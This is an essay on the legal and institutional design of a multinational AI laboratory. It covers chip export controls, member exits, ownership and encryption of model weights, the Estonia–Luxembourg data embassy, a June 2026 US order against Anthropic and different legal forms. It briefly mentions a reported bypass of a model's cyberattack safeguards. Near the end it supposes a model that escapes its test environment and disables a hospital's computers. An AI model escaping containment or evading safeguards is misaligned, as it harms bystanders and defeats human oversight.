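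The laboratory's immunity might stop a member from seizing the chips, but it would not cancel the licence conditions. The United States could respond to a breach by blocking the next order or forbidding the manufacturer to repair the existing machines. Proposed remote "kill switches" would give it more direct control.

Export conditions could also complicate decisions that seem internal to the laboratory. If it followed EuroHPC's model, it might need American permission to transfer an old cluster to the computing centre that hosted it. It might also need permission to admit a new member country whose researchers would use the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so a laboratory with ITER's membership, which includes both countries, might be unable to buy the best chips.

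If the exporting state were a member, the others could ask it to commit in the founding treaty to licensing chips, repairs and spare parts for as long as the treaty lasted. ITER's members instead kept their freedom to apply export controls. A laboratory without the exporting state as a member would have less to bargain with. The January regulation lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts for advanced processors that all the gigafactories can use. This may secure better terms from manufacturers, but they cannot waive American law.

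### Should a departing member get its money back?

Suppose a joint laboratory buys a €10 billion cluster and one member pays 30 per cent, or €3 billion. The laboratory writes off the cost evenly over five years, so the cluster's book value falls by €2 billion a year.

| Years since purchase | Value of the cluster | Member's 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €10 billion | €3 billion |
| 1 | €8 billion | €2.4 billion |
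| 2 | €6 billion | €1.8 billion |
| 3 | €4 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 4 | €2 billion | €0.6 billion |
| 5 | €0 | €0 |

If the member leaves after three years, the treaty could entitle it to €1.2 billion or let the laboratory keep everything.

A payout would make governments more willing to join, because a later government could recover part of the investment. But selling chips to raise the money would shrink the cluster, so the remaining members would probably have to pay. A member with a 20 per cent share would owe about €343 million, on top of its part of the running costs that the departing member no longer covered. Each departure would make staying more expensive for the others, and a government that expected several members to leave would have a reason to leave first.

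Forfeiture, the rule at CERN, avoids that bill. The departing member loses €1.2 billion and the others keep the whole cluster, though they have to cover the departing member's share of the running costs. The deterrent to leaving is strongest just after the purchase and disappears after five years, when the laboratory needs another €10 billion to replace the cluster. A government that wanted to leave could wait until then and refuse to contribute.

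The laboratory could avoid this by buying €2 billion of chips every year instead of €10 billion every five years. Once the programme was established, its chips would always be worth between €4 billion and €6 billion, so a 30 per cent member would forfeit between €1.2 billion and €1.8 billion by leaving. But the laboratory would then have a mixture of old and new chips, which are harder to use together for a single large training run.

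Forfeiture would also give the other members a financial reason to expel a member. They could remove the 30 per cent member after three years and keep its €1.2 billion. The treaty could require a payout to an expelled member unless an independent tribunal found that it had seriously broken its obligations. Without that exception, a government might misbehave deliberately to be expelled and paid.

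The departing member could also take its payment in compute. If EuroHPC had owned part of a gigafactory and then transferred it to the consortium, the January regulation would have converted the residual value into hours for the EU. In this example, €1.2 billion would buy 30 per cent of the cluster's hours for its remaining two years. The other members would need no cash, but they would lose those hours and share the cluster with a government that had just left. That might suit a friendly departure, such as one caused by a budget crisis. Handing over 30 per cent of the chips would separate the two sides completely, but it might need an export licence.

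Whatever form the payment took, the members would have to agree on what the chips were worth. Writing them off evenly is an accounting convention, and the result may not match their market value. If much better chips came out in the second year, the €4 billion cluster might sell for €2 billion, and a payout based on the accounts would be twice what the member's share was worth. In a chip shortage, the accounting value might be too low. The treaty could set the payout at the lower of the accounting value and an independent valuation, which would favour the members that stayed.

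The positions reverse if the host leaves and the cluster stays on its territory. After three years, the other members' 70 per cent would be worth €2.8 billion. EuroHPC's rule on residual value would give the laboratory a claim for that amount, but the Gulf states' experience in Egypt suggests that collecting it could take many years. The founders could require the host to provide a guarantee from a bank in another country before the first chips arrived. The guarantee could start at €7 billion, the value of the other members' share when the cluster is new, and fall by €1.4 billion a year as the chips lost value.

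## Could an international organisation own the model weights, and would ownership matter?

A founding treaty could make an international organisation the owner of its model weights in one sentence, as ITER's treaty does for its staff's inventions. Ownership would protect the weights less well than it protects a reactor, because anyone with access can copy them without removing the original. The organisation would therefore have to keep the weights secret even from its own members, including the one that hosts its computers.

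### What the law protects

It is unclear what kind of property model weights are. Copyright normally covers works that a person has created. Engineers choose a model's design and training data, but an automatic process sets the weights, so a court might decide that they have no author.

Trade-secret law fits better. In most countries it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Unpublished model weights should qualify. But the law only helps against people who obtained the secret improperly, and most of the protection ends once the secret is out. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights as soon as somebody publishes them.

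An international organisation's archives are also inviolable, unlike a company's. CERN's Protocol protects documents in any form, so a file of weights would probably count. This protection does not depend on whether the weights have an author, and it binds governments, which could otherwise change their own copyright and trade-secret laws. The American statute, *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations* in the U.S. Code, makes archives inviolable in one short sentence, so an American judge might have to decide whether a working AI model is an archive.

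Founders could remove most of this doubt by stating in the treaty that the weights, every copy of them and any model developed from them belong to the organisation and form part of its archives.

### Why a copy defeats ownership

If France seized the Large Hadron Collider's tunnel, everyone would know, and CERN would lose the use of it. A tribunal could order France to return it, which would repair most of the harm.

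Copying weights is different. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a ten-gigabit connection could send it abroad in under half an hour. The laboratory would still have its file and might not know that it had been copied. If the laboratory found out, a tribunal could order the government to delete its copies, but nobody could check that it had deleted them all.

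However, the ease of copying the weights also helps the organisation. When Egypt kept the factories of the Arab Organization for Industrialization (AOI), the Gulf states were left without any. If a host state seized a data centre, members with a copy elsewhere would still have the model. But each extra copy gives somebody another chance to steal it.

Ownership still has some uses. If a company sold a service based on stolen weights, the organisation could sue it in any member state where the organisation can go to court. A departing member would have no right to take a copy, unless the founders had copied ITER's rule that former members keep their licences. The organisation would also have its own claim against a government that stole the weights, though it would need that government's consent to take the claim to a tribunal.

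### Estonia's data in Luxembourg

Estonia has already negotiated a treaty to protect its data on another country's territory. It keeps copies of important government data and systems in Luxembourg, in what is often called a data embassy, so that the state can keep working if an attack destroys the originals.

Estonia could have relied on the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects embassies, but it was unclear whether the convention covered servers. Laura Kask, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, said Estonia did not want to be the first to go to court to find out.

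Luxembourg and Estonia signed their own agreement in June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017) contains the text and the Luxembourg government's explanatory notes. Luxembourg's government specified that the data centre is not an embassy, although its immunities closely follow those of an embassy.

The agreement treats everything Estonia stores in the Luxembourg data centre as Estonian archives, exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution. Estonia owns the equipment, which is immune from all legal process. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the rooms without the approval of Estonia's representative, though they may presume approval in a fire or another emergency requiring immediate action. Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own, and may not censor or restrict the data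 centre's communications, which Estonia may encrypt.

These terms are stronger than CERN's in one way. CERN's agreements all let a state take measures for its own security, but the Estonian agreement has no such exception, so a hostile official would have to claim an emergency. Either government can start binding arbitration, and the President of the International Court of Justice can appoint an arbitrator if one side refuses to.

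Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it would its own archives until it finds a legal representative. This would matter if another country occupied Estonia, or if two groups claimed to be its government. The English courts faced a similar question when Egypt's version of the AOI claimed to be the original.

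A joint laboratory could use almost the same text for a backup of its weights. Monaco has used the idea too, opening its own data centre in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

But the agreement protects Estonia against a small, friendly host that has little use for Estonian records, while a powerful AI model would tempt almost any host. The agreement also gives no immunity to people, so a technician who knew the passwords would be subject to ordinary Luxembourg law. And Estonia has no co-owners, whereas a laboratory's members might want to steal from each other.

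### A draft treaty that gives the models to an organisation

The philosopher William MacAskill tried to solve that problem in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries build it together through an organisation modelled on Intelsat. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

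The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to making advanced chips. The organisation would pay one or more companies to develop the models, and the members would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. Under a draft treaty in the appendix, the organisation would own all the resulting intellectual property, including the models.

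MacAskill also wants to guard against an American takeover of the data centres once the project has created AGI. Half of the computing capacity would be on American territory, partly because the United States would not join otherwise. He suggests giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, and dividing the encrypted weights among the founders so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Neither safeguard appears in the draft treaty.

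The American share of the votes would also matter. Votes depend on equity in the project, though only countries could vote. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that comply with the project's rules, and non-founding countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

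The draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote for major decisions, and the United States would fall short of that if countries held all the equity. But companies' shares carry no votes, so the American percentage of the vote rises as companies buy more shares. That percentage also depends on whether the 10 per cent for compliant countries carries votes, which the draft leaves open. MacAskill would limit the board to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, so most compliant countries might not be represented.

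| Equity that other countries buy, out of 23 per cent | American votes if the 10 per cent counts | American votes if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 per cent (52 of 77) | 77.6 per cent (52 of 67) |
| 10 per cent | 59.8 per cent (52 of 87) | 67.5 per cent (52 of 77) |
| All 23 per cent | 52 per cent (52 of 100) | 57.8 per cent (52 of 90) |

If companies bought all 23 per cent, the United States could pass any major decision alone. It could probably also do so on the first day, before anyone had bought that equity. Under the draft treaty, major decisions include publishing the weights, transferring the intellectual property to a private company and amending the treaty. The United States could therefore use the organisation's rules to give the models to an American company, or change the rules before the other countries had bought enough votes to stop it.

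MacAskill's main text would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need five others. The draft treaty leaves out this requirement, perhaps by oversight. Without it, the organisation's ownership of the models would depend on American goodwill. ITER's members have stronger protection, because all of them must approve an amendment.

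### How to split a key among nine governments

MacAskill suggests splitting the weights with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces so that at least a chosen number of them are needed to recover it.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Somebody draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The line reaches 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three, and each person receives one of these points. The people holding 10 and 13 can see that the line rises by 3 and work back to 7. Someone with only the 10 learns nothing useful, because lines from any starting height can pass through that point. Real systems use arithmetic in which a single piece gives no hint at all.

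The founders could encrypt the weights with a short key and split the key into nine pieces, any six of which would recover it. The pieces would be points on a curve that any six points determine, just as two points determine a straight line. Splitting the weights themselves would be harder, because each piece would be about as large as the weights. The laboratory could then store the encrypted file in several countries, and a thief who copied it would also need pieces from six governments.

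If a change of politics led as many as three founders to leave or refuse to cooperate, the other six could still use the model. The five English-speaking founders could not unlock it without help from one of the chip-making countries.

It also gives the United States no more power than New Zealand. The other eight founders could unlock the weights against American wishes, although they could never outvote the United States on the board. An American government that paid for half the project would probably object. The founders could instead split the key into two parts, giving one to the United States and dividing the other among the remaining eight, so that unlocking the weights would require the United States and any five others. But a later American government could make the model useless to everyone else by refusing to supply its part.

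A departing founder would also keep its piece of the key. The others could re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but the old pieces would still decrypt any old copy that somebody had kept.

### Running the model on somebody's territory

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a data centre has to decrypt them on its chips to run the model, and those chips are always in some country. If six governments agreed to unlock the model for ordinary use in Texas, the American government could enter the building while the model was running. Some chips keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, which makes theft harder, but a government that controlled the building would have plenty of time to attack the hardware.

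The laboratory could avoid this by dividing the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so a German data centre could run the first half of them and an American one the rest. Generating each word would require a round trip across the Atlantic, which takes roughly a tenth of a second. The model would answer slowly, and training it would be slower still. Each host would also have half the weights, which would make it easier to rebuild the rest.

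MacAskill's kill switches are meant to stop a host that seizes the machines. They would work only if the other founders acted before the host disconnected the switches, and they could not destroy a copy that the host had already made.

Switches would also let any founder sabotage the project if it could use one alone. Suppose each founder independently had a one in fifty chance each year of electing a government that would use its switch. With nine founders, the project would have about a one in six chance each year of losing its data centres. Founders who want to protect the project from one member's politics should therefore not let any member use a switch alone.

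MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions an alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. This limits the damage one founder can do, but the organisation would no longer own the machines. The founders could also require three of them to act together to use the switches, so that one hostile government could not do so alone.

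If the United States did take over the American half, both sides would have the model. Eight other founders would remain, enough to unlock a stored copy, which they could run in their own data centres. They would be in a much better position than the Gulf states were in 1979. But a model soon falls behind newer ones, and the side with the better engineers and suppliers would build its successor first.

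### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The American government can control a model without entering a data centre. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

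The government believed somebody had found a way around the safeguards that prevent Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. The Commerce Department withdrew the order after reassessing the risks, and Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access resumed on 1 July.

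American allies lost access along with everyone else, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that the model was important to some allied governments' security. Those governments had no say in the decision and no treaty to invoke.

The order also affected Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the model received approval for general release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the American think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides when companies can release their best models, although its review programme is officially voluntary. The government has not published the programme's rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether they prevent developers from sharing models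 with foreign governments, which a joint laboratory would have to do every day.

### Would immunity have stopped the order?

An international organisation's immunity would probably not have stopped the order, because the Commerce Department addressed it to an American company. If a joint laboratory had hired Anthropic to build and run its model, the American statute on international organisations would have barred officials from searching or confiscating the laboratory's property, "by whomsoever held", including the weights on Anthropic's servers. But an order to keep foreigners away from a model does not take anything. The laboratory would still own the model, but only Americans and permanent residents could use it.

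The statute exempts organisations from customs duties and property taxes, among other things, but not from export controls. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* includes international organisations in the term "foreign person", and giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. If export controls covered the weights, an American developer could need a licence to give them to the laboratory that owned them, even if both were in the United States.

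As with chips, moving the weights abroad would not end American authority over them. A laboratory that sent controlled weights from its Dutch site to its Japanese site could need an American licence.

The June order was legally weak, but its weakness would not help a joint laboratory much. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreigner inside the United States receives an export only if somebody releases technology to them. A person who uses a chatbot never sees the weights, so the essay argues that ordinary use is probably not a release. Access to the weights probably is one, and Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls. A laboratory whose foreign staff worked directly on the weights would therefore be easier to restrict than Anthropic's customers were.

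The United States has no general rule requiring a licence to export weights. The Biden administration wrote one, but it was never enforced, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally cancelled it in November. The June order did not need one, because the department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation.

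American judges might still limit this power. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects. Regulations already exempt widely available software, so a laboratory that published its weights would probably escape the controls, but its weights would no longer be secret.

The laboratory would be somewhat safer if it ran its own data centre in the United States, because the government could not simply instruct a contractor to switch off the model. The organisation would be largely immune from lawsuits and seizure, and its employees would be immune for their official acts. Immunity would make the export rules hard to enforce against the laboratory, but breaking them would still be unlawful. The president could also withdraw the immunity, and the government could order American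 companies to stop supplying chips, software or electricity.

Founders could ask the United States to extend any treaty promise on chip exports to transfers of weights between the organisation and its members, and to back it with binding arbitration. But Anthropic's models were back within three weeks, and an arbitration tribunal would take much longer than that to decide anything. To keep running in the meantime, the laboratory would need a working copy of the model outside the United States, enough chips to run it and at least six founders willing to unlock it.

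### What the developer's engineers know

MacAskill's organisation would own the models, but the engineers who built them would work for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They would know how they prepared the data, which experiments failed and how to keep a training run stable on 100,000 chips. With that knowledge and enough computing power, a company could build a similar model without copying the weights.

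The project's ban on outside training would prevent this while the developer's government remained a member. If the United States withdrew, it could lift the ban and let the company train models outside the project. The other members would have the old model and a claim against the company for breach of contract, but an American court would probably decide that claim. They might also have few people who knew how to train the next model.

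A company could also bring software and methods it had developed before the project. Unless the contract gave the organisation a permanent licence to use them, the organisation could own a model it had no right to keep improving. ITER's rules on older patents and trade secrets would be a useful starting point, but the organisation would also need to receive the training code, the data and full records of each run as the work progressed.

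Outsiders can also extract some of the knowledge through distillation, in which they send a model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to its models. A joint laboratory that let its members' companies use its model would face the same problem, and owning the weights would not help, because distillation does not copy them.

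A dispute between the contractor and its own government is also a risk. Before the June order, the Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic from military work as a "supply chain risk", in a dispute unrelated to any international project. If the laboratory's only developer had a similar dispute with Washington, the other members would suffer the consequences.

The organisation could reduce its dependence by employing the core engineers directly, as CERN employs the people who run its accelerators. It would have to match the salaries of the leading AI companies, and export controls might prevent its foreign staff from working on the weights in the United States. It could also hire a second developer in another member state and require the two to share their methods. That would cost more and give more people access to the secrets, but no single government could then take away everyone who knew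 how to build the next model.

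## Would a company or a European Union body protect a joint AI laboratory as well as a treaty organisation?

Governments could build a joint AI laboratory without founding an international organisation. They could ask the European Union to set up a joint undertaking, as it did with EuroHPC, or register a company and buy shares in it. Either would be quicker than a treaty, but the founders would also need to know how well the laboratory would withstand a hostile member or host state, how easily they could change its rules later, and whether anyone outside could hold it to account.

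### The case for a treaty

Many European AI researchers have wanted a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years. CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories, has listed six reasons for CERN's success. The first is its treaty, which gave CERN political legitimacy and financial stability. The others are its independence from industry and from any single government, a Council with one scientific and one political delegate from each country, long-term funding, a single site, and a steady exchange of scientists with the member states. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE's board, complain that the European Commission has borrowed CERN's name for its AI gigafactories and for a bundle of research grants, neither of which has these features.

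The list may not be in order of importance, and one laboratory's history cannot show which feature mattered most. The treaty also secures funding less firmly than CAIRNE suggests, because members can leave and nobody can force a parliament to pay. It helps mainly because a government has to take a public decision to stop paying, as Austria's science minister found in 2009.

The usual argument against a treaty is that it takes too long. CERN's convention came into force fourteen months after the founders signed it, and ITER's took eleven months. Before signing, ITER's founders had spent about a year and a half arguing over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan. An AI laboratory that lost three years this way would start well behind its competitors.

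Founders can shorten the wait for a treaty to enter into force by applying it provisionally, as Europe did with the ITER agreement, but they can do little to speed up a dispute over who will host the laboratory.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has shown that states can agree a treaty on AI quickly. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to a Chinese foreign ministry announcement in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to come into force.

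WAICO is to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help countries build their skills, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and support the United Nations' work on AI governance (Magliveras, 2026). All of this is limited to civilian uses. WAICO is not a laboratory, and none of these functions requires it to train a model or own a data centre, so its members have not had to agree on who would hold the chips or the weights.

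This probably explains the speed. Most members have promised little beyond an annual contribution, which the Council will set using the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union. They can leave on a year's notice.

WAICO's agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. It has its own Council, Secretariat and budget, so under the International Court of Justice's 1949 reasoning it would very probably have international legal personality once the agreement was in force. But 38 states are a small minority of the world's states, and those outside WAICO, such as the United States, would not have to recognise that status.

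WAICO's protection in Shanghai will depend on the terms it gets from China. One precedent is China's *Headquarters Agreement* with the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which settles the bank's legal status, privileges and immunities. A similar agreement would protect WAICO's offices and files. It would have much less to protect than a laboratory's host-state agreement, and China would have less reason to break it.

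China cannot formally control WAICO's decisions. If the Council cannot reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. If all 38 joined, 26 would make a quorum, and as few as 18 votes could pass a decision against China's wishes. But WAICO could start with only three members, and two of them could then decide everything. Magliveras thinks this would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

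China's influence is more likely to come from its technology. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, most members have limited technical capabilities, and it is unclear whether they will adopt Chinese standards.

### A joint undertaking under EU law

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also wants a CERN for AI but would not copy CERN's legal form. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) sets out its plan for a laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. The laboratory would have to start soon after its formal proposal, pay competitive salaries, sell products and take private as well as public money. It would also have to stay under public control, share the benefits among its funders and admit countries outside the EU as full members.

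The think tank commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to carry out a legal comparison of six models: CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the European Research Infrastructure Consortium, and imec, a Belgian non-profit chip research centre. The comparison favoured a joint undertaking, the form that EuroHPC has. Its legal basis is Article 187 of one of the EU's two main treaties, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

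Petropoulos and colleagues reject an organisation like CERN because it would take too long to set up. They reject the European Research Council's structure because it cannot act as a legal entity or do joint research with companies. They give no reason for rejecting the research consortium or imec. The consortium is probably unsuitable because EU rules allow it only limited commercial activity. Imec's form deserved more discussion, because a national non-profit company would be the quickest of the six to create.

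Petropoulos and colleagues cite EuroHPC, which became operational ten months after the Commission proposed it, as evidence that an EU body can be set up quickly. That count is generous, because the Commission ran EuroHPC itself until September 2020, more than two and a half years after the proposal. EU auditors found that EuroHPC still had only 36 staff in 2023, which EuroHPC blamed partly on the shortage of specialists. It had also chosen to apply the EU's restrictive employment rules, which Petropoulos and colleagues say an AI laboratory must avoid.

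A joint undertaking protects a project well from any one EU government. The Council of the European Union adopts its founding regulation by qualified majority, which normally means at least 55 per cent of the member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A new government in one country could therefore neither repeal the regulation nor stop the others from improving it. The project's funding is less secure, because the EU's long-term budget needs unanimous agreement roughly every seven years and one government could delay it.

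A host state that turned hostile to the laboratory would have to answer to the EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings French and German judges already apply. This is stronger protection than CERN has in Switzerland, but it ends if the host leaves the EU.

The majority rule also makes it easy to change a joint project's aims. The January 2026 regulation that extended EuroHPC's work to AI gigafactories also dropped EuroHPC's focus on civilian uses. At ITER, that change would have needed every member's approval. A government that had joined EuroHPC because of its civilian focus might have preferred a rule requiring unanimous approval, even though it is slower.

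A joint undertaking would protect EU countries from each other, but it would not protect members outside the EU from the EU itself. The plan depends on having Britain, Switzerland and Canada as early members. They could have seats on the joint undertaking's board but no votes in the Council of the European Union, which could rewrite the regulation without them. Their place would also normally depend on an association agreement with an EU research programme, and Britain spent almost three years without one after Brexit.

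### European XFEL and its Russian shareholder

European XFEL, a research centre near Hamburg that makes very intense flashes of X-rays, is a non-profit limited company under German law. The governments behind it signed a convention in 2009 that commits them to funding it but does not create an international organisation. Research institutes from the participating countries hold the company's shares. The company employs the staff and has no immunity, so German courts and regulators treat it like any other employer.

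Russia paid about 27 per cent of the cost of building European XFEL, more than any country except Germany, and the Kurchatov Institute, a state laboratory in Moscow, became the second-largest shareholder. European XFEL suspended its cooperation with Russian institutions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the Kurchatov Institute kept its shares.

Changing the articles of a German limited company takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so a shareholder with just over a quarter can block any change. A stake proportional to what Russia paid would be enough to do this. The other shareholders were therefore in a similar position to ITER's members, who cannot amend their treaty without Russia.

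However, a company can have a member expelled, which ITER cannot. German courts can expel a shareholder for a serious reason if the company pays for the shares. A judge would have to decide whether invading another country was a serious reason, and the compensation could be large. But founders could avoid both difficulties by setting out the grounds for expulsion and the price of the shares in the articles of association from the beginning. They could also forbid shareholders to sell without the others' consent, so that a departing government could not pass its stake to a rival.

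A company's main weakness is that its host state can take control of it. In April 2022 the German economy ministry put Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of Russia's state gas company, under the trusteeship of the energy regulator, which took over its shareholders' voting rights. By the end of the year the German government owned the company. Most European governments approved, since gas supplies were at stake. A later German government could use the same powers against a joint laboratory set up as a German company if it quarrelled with the other shareholders, and no host-state agreement would forbid it.

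The host also has influence over European XFEL through the German laboratory DESY, which holds more than half of the shares and runs the accelerator. The other shareholders could not operate the machine without DESY, even if they had every legal right to it.

### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a company could still be the best form for developing AGI. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more corporations do the work, with shareholders from all over the world. The host government would set rules for responsible development, the companies would strengthen their internal governance, and the arrangement would include measures to make expropriation less likely. International agreements could come later where useful.

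This proposal's main strength is speed, because the companies already exist. Governments could buy shares through a pension or sovereign wealth fund without first designing an institution. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but claims it is more inclusive and practical than projects modelled on CERN, Intelsat or the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI arrives soon. The model also relies on property rules that courts and investors have long used.

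Wide shareholding could discourage a seizure. If pension funds in forty countries owned part of an American laboratory, a president who nationalised it would anger forty governments. American savers would own much of it too, and investors might demand higher returns from other American companies. The US Constitution would also require the government to compensate the shareholders.

Foreign shareholders did not protect the Russian oil company Yukos. It had many Western investors when the Russian state began to demand huge back taxes from it in 2003, and it was bankrupt by 2006. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal awarded its former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay. The United States has stronger courts and more to lose from frightening investors, so it would probably hesitate for longer. But governments seize companies for their oil or technology, and foreign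 shareholders' anger would matter less as an AI model became more valuable.

Losing access to a model may also be a greater concern than expropriation. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 took no shares, so a foreign shareholder would have kept its stake but been unable to use the company's product. Shares give a government a claim on profits, and a vote if it owns enough of them. A government that joined a laboratory to get reliable access to a model would need a separate agreement with the host state.

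### Choosing between the forms

| | Treaty organisation | EU joint undertaking | Company under national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of creation | One year to several | About a year, longer to run independently | Weeks, or none if it already exists |
| Protection from one member | Strong for property, weak for unpaid contributions | Strong among EU states, weak for partners outside | Depends on the articles and the size of each stake |
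| Protection from the host | Strong rights, few means of enforcing them | Strong while the host stays in the EU | Weak, because the host's ordinary law applies |
| Changing course | Slow, and often needs every member | Qualified majority of EU states | Usually a shareholder vote |
| Accountability to outsiders | Weak unless the treaty provides for it | EU courts and auditors | National courts and regulators |

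A joint undertaking would suit a group of EU states that trusted the EU's institutions. A group that included Canada, Japan or South Korea would have more reason to want a treaty, since those countries could not rely on EU law or on each other's courts.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) discusses the second kind of group. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the memo, and Hoos is one of its 29 writers. It is meant for "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some compute but too little of either to keep up alone. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI compute at the time of writing, and the memo projects that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion to build in 2028.

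The proposed partnership would have a few core sites, so not every member would host one. Countries could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on their contributions. Members would oversee the partnership, but its appointed leaders would run it without asking for permission at every step. The partnership could start on rented machines and should then rely less on compute owned by foreign companies.

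The memo leaves the legal form to the founders, and its precedents include both CERN, which has a treaty, and Airbus, which began as a consortium under French law. But the design it proposes affects the choice. Having sites in several countries protects the project from any one host, which CAIRNE's single site would not do. Contributions of compute raise the same difficulty as ITER's unfinished parts, because a member could keep its machines when it left. The project's leaders have to act quickly, so a treaty would have to reserve unanimity for a short list of decisions, such as transferring the weights or changing the voting shares.

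The founders could also set up a small treaty organisation to own the chips and weights, and have it wholly own a company that hires engineers at market salaries, signs contracts and sells services. A customer could sue the company but could not seize the chips. A government that took over the company would get its contracts, including those with employees, but would have no legal claim to the weights.

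The governments could also start with a company and replace it later with a treaty organisation. The company could begin work within months while they negotiated the treaty, and its articles could oblige it to transfer everything to the new organisation when the treaty came into force. The risk is that the host country would gain bargaining power every month, because the laboratory would already be running there. The other governments could limit this risk by putting their largest payments into an account that released the money only after the host had ratified the treaty.

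### Would immunity put a dangerous laboratory beyond the law?

Suppose a joint laboratory with CERN's immunities is testing a new model that escapes its test environment and disables a Spanish hospital's computers. The hospital could not sue the laboratory. Spanish and host-state inspectors could not enter the building without the Director-General's consent, and the engineers would be immune from legal proceedings over what they had done at work. The Council could waive the immunity, but its members would be the governments that had paid for the model and might want to use it.

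This problem is more serious for an AI laboratory than for CERN, whose accelerators are unlikely to harm anyone far from the site. A company in the same position would face lawsuits, fines and possibly prosecution, and that prospect might make it more careful. A treaty organisation has several governments watching it, and one of them might object to a reckless experiment. But they might all fear falling behind a rival, and an accident would embarrass all of them.

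The founders decide which immunities to write into the treaty, however, and they can separate those that protect the laboratory from those that merely shield it from liability. Keeping a hostile government away from the chips and weights requires inviolability and immunity from seizure, but not immunity from a hospital's claim for damages.

Founders could add one sentence extending CERN's exception to immunity for vehicle accidents to AI systems, so that nobody would have to ask the Council for a waiver. Insurance or a reserve fund would pay the damages, and the plaintiff could not seize the laboratory's equipment. An independent panel could decide whether to lift staff immunity, since it would be less tempted than the Council to protect a senior engineer who had hidden a bad test result. The International Criminal Court's agreement on immunities shows that a treaty can be this detailed,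 with two articles on waiver and another on cooperation with national authorities.

The founders could make the laboratory obey the host's safety rules, as ITER obeys French nuclear law. That works at ITER because France had regulated reactors for decades, but AI law is newer and has large gaps. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally does not apply to research on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service, so a laboratory that only used its models internally might have few rules to obey.

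The treaty would therefore need its own safety rules. The laboratory could write them and outside authorities could certify them, as CERN and its host states do for radiation. The treaty could also let the host enforce only laws that apply equally to every AI developer on its territory, so that a hostile government could not impose impossible requirements on the laboratory without imposing them on its own companies as well.

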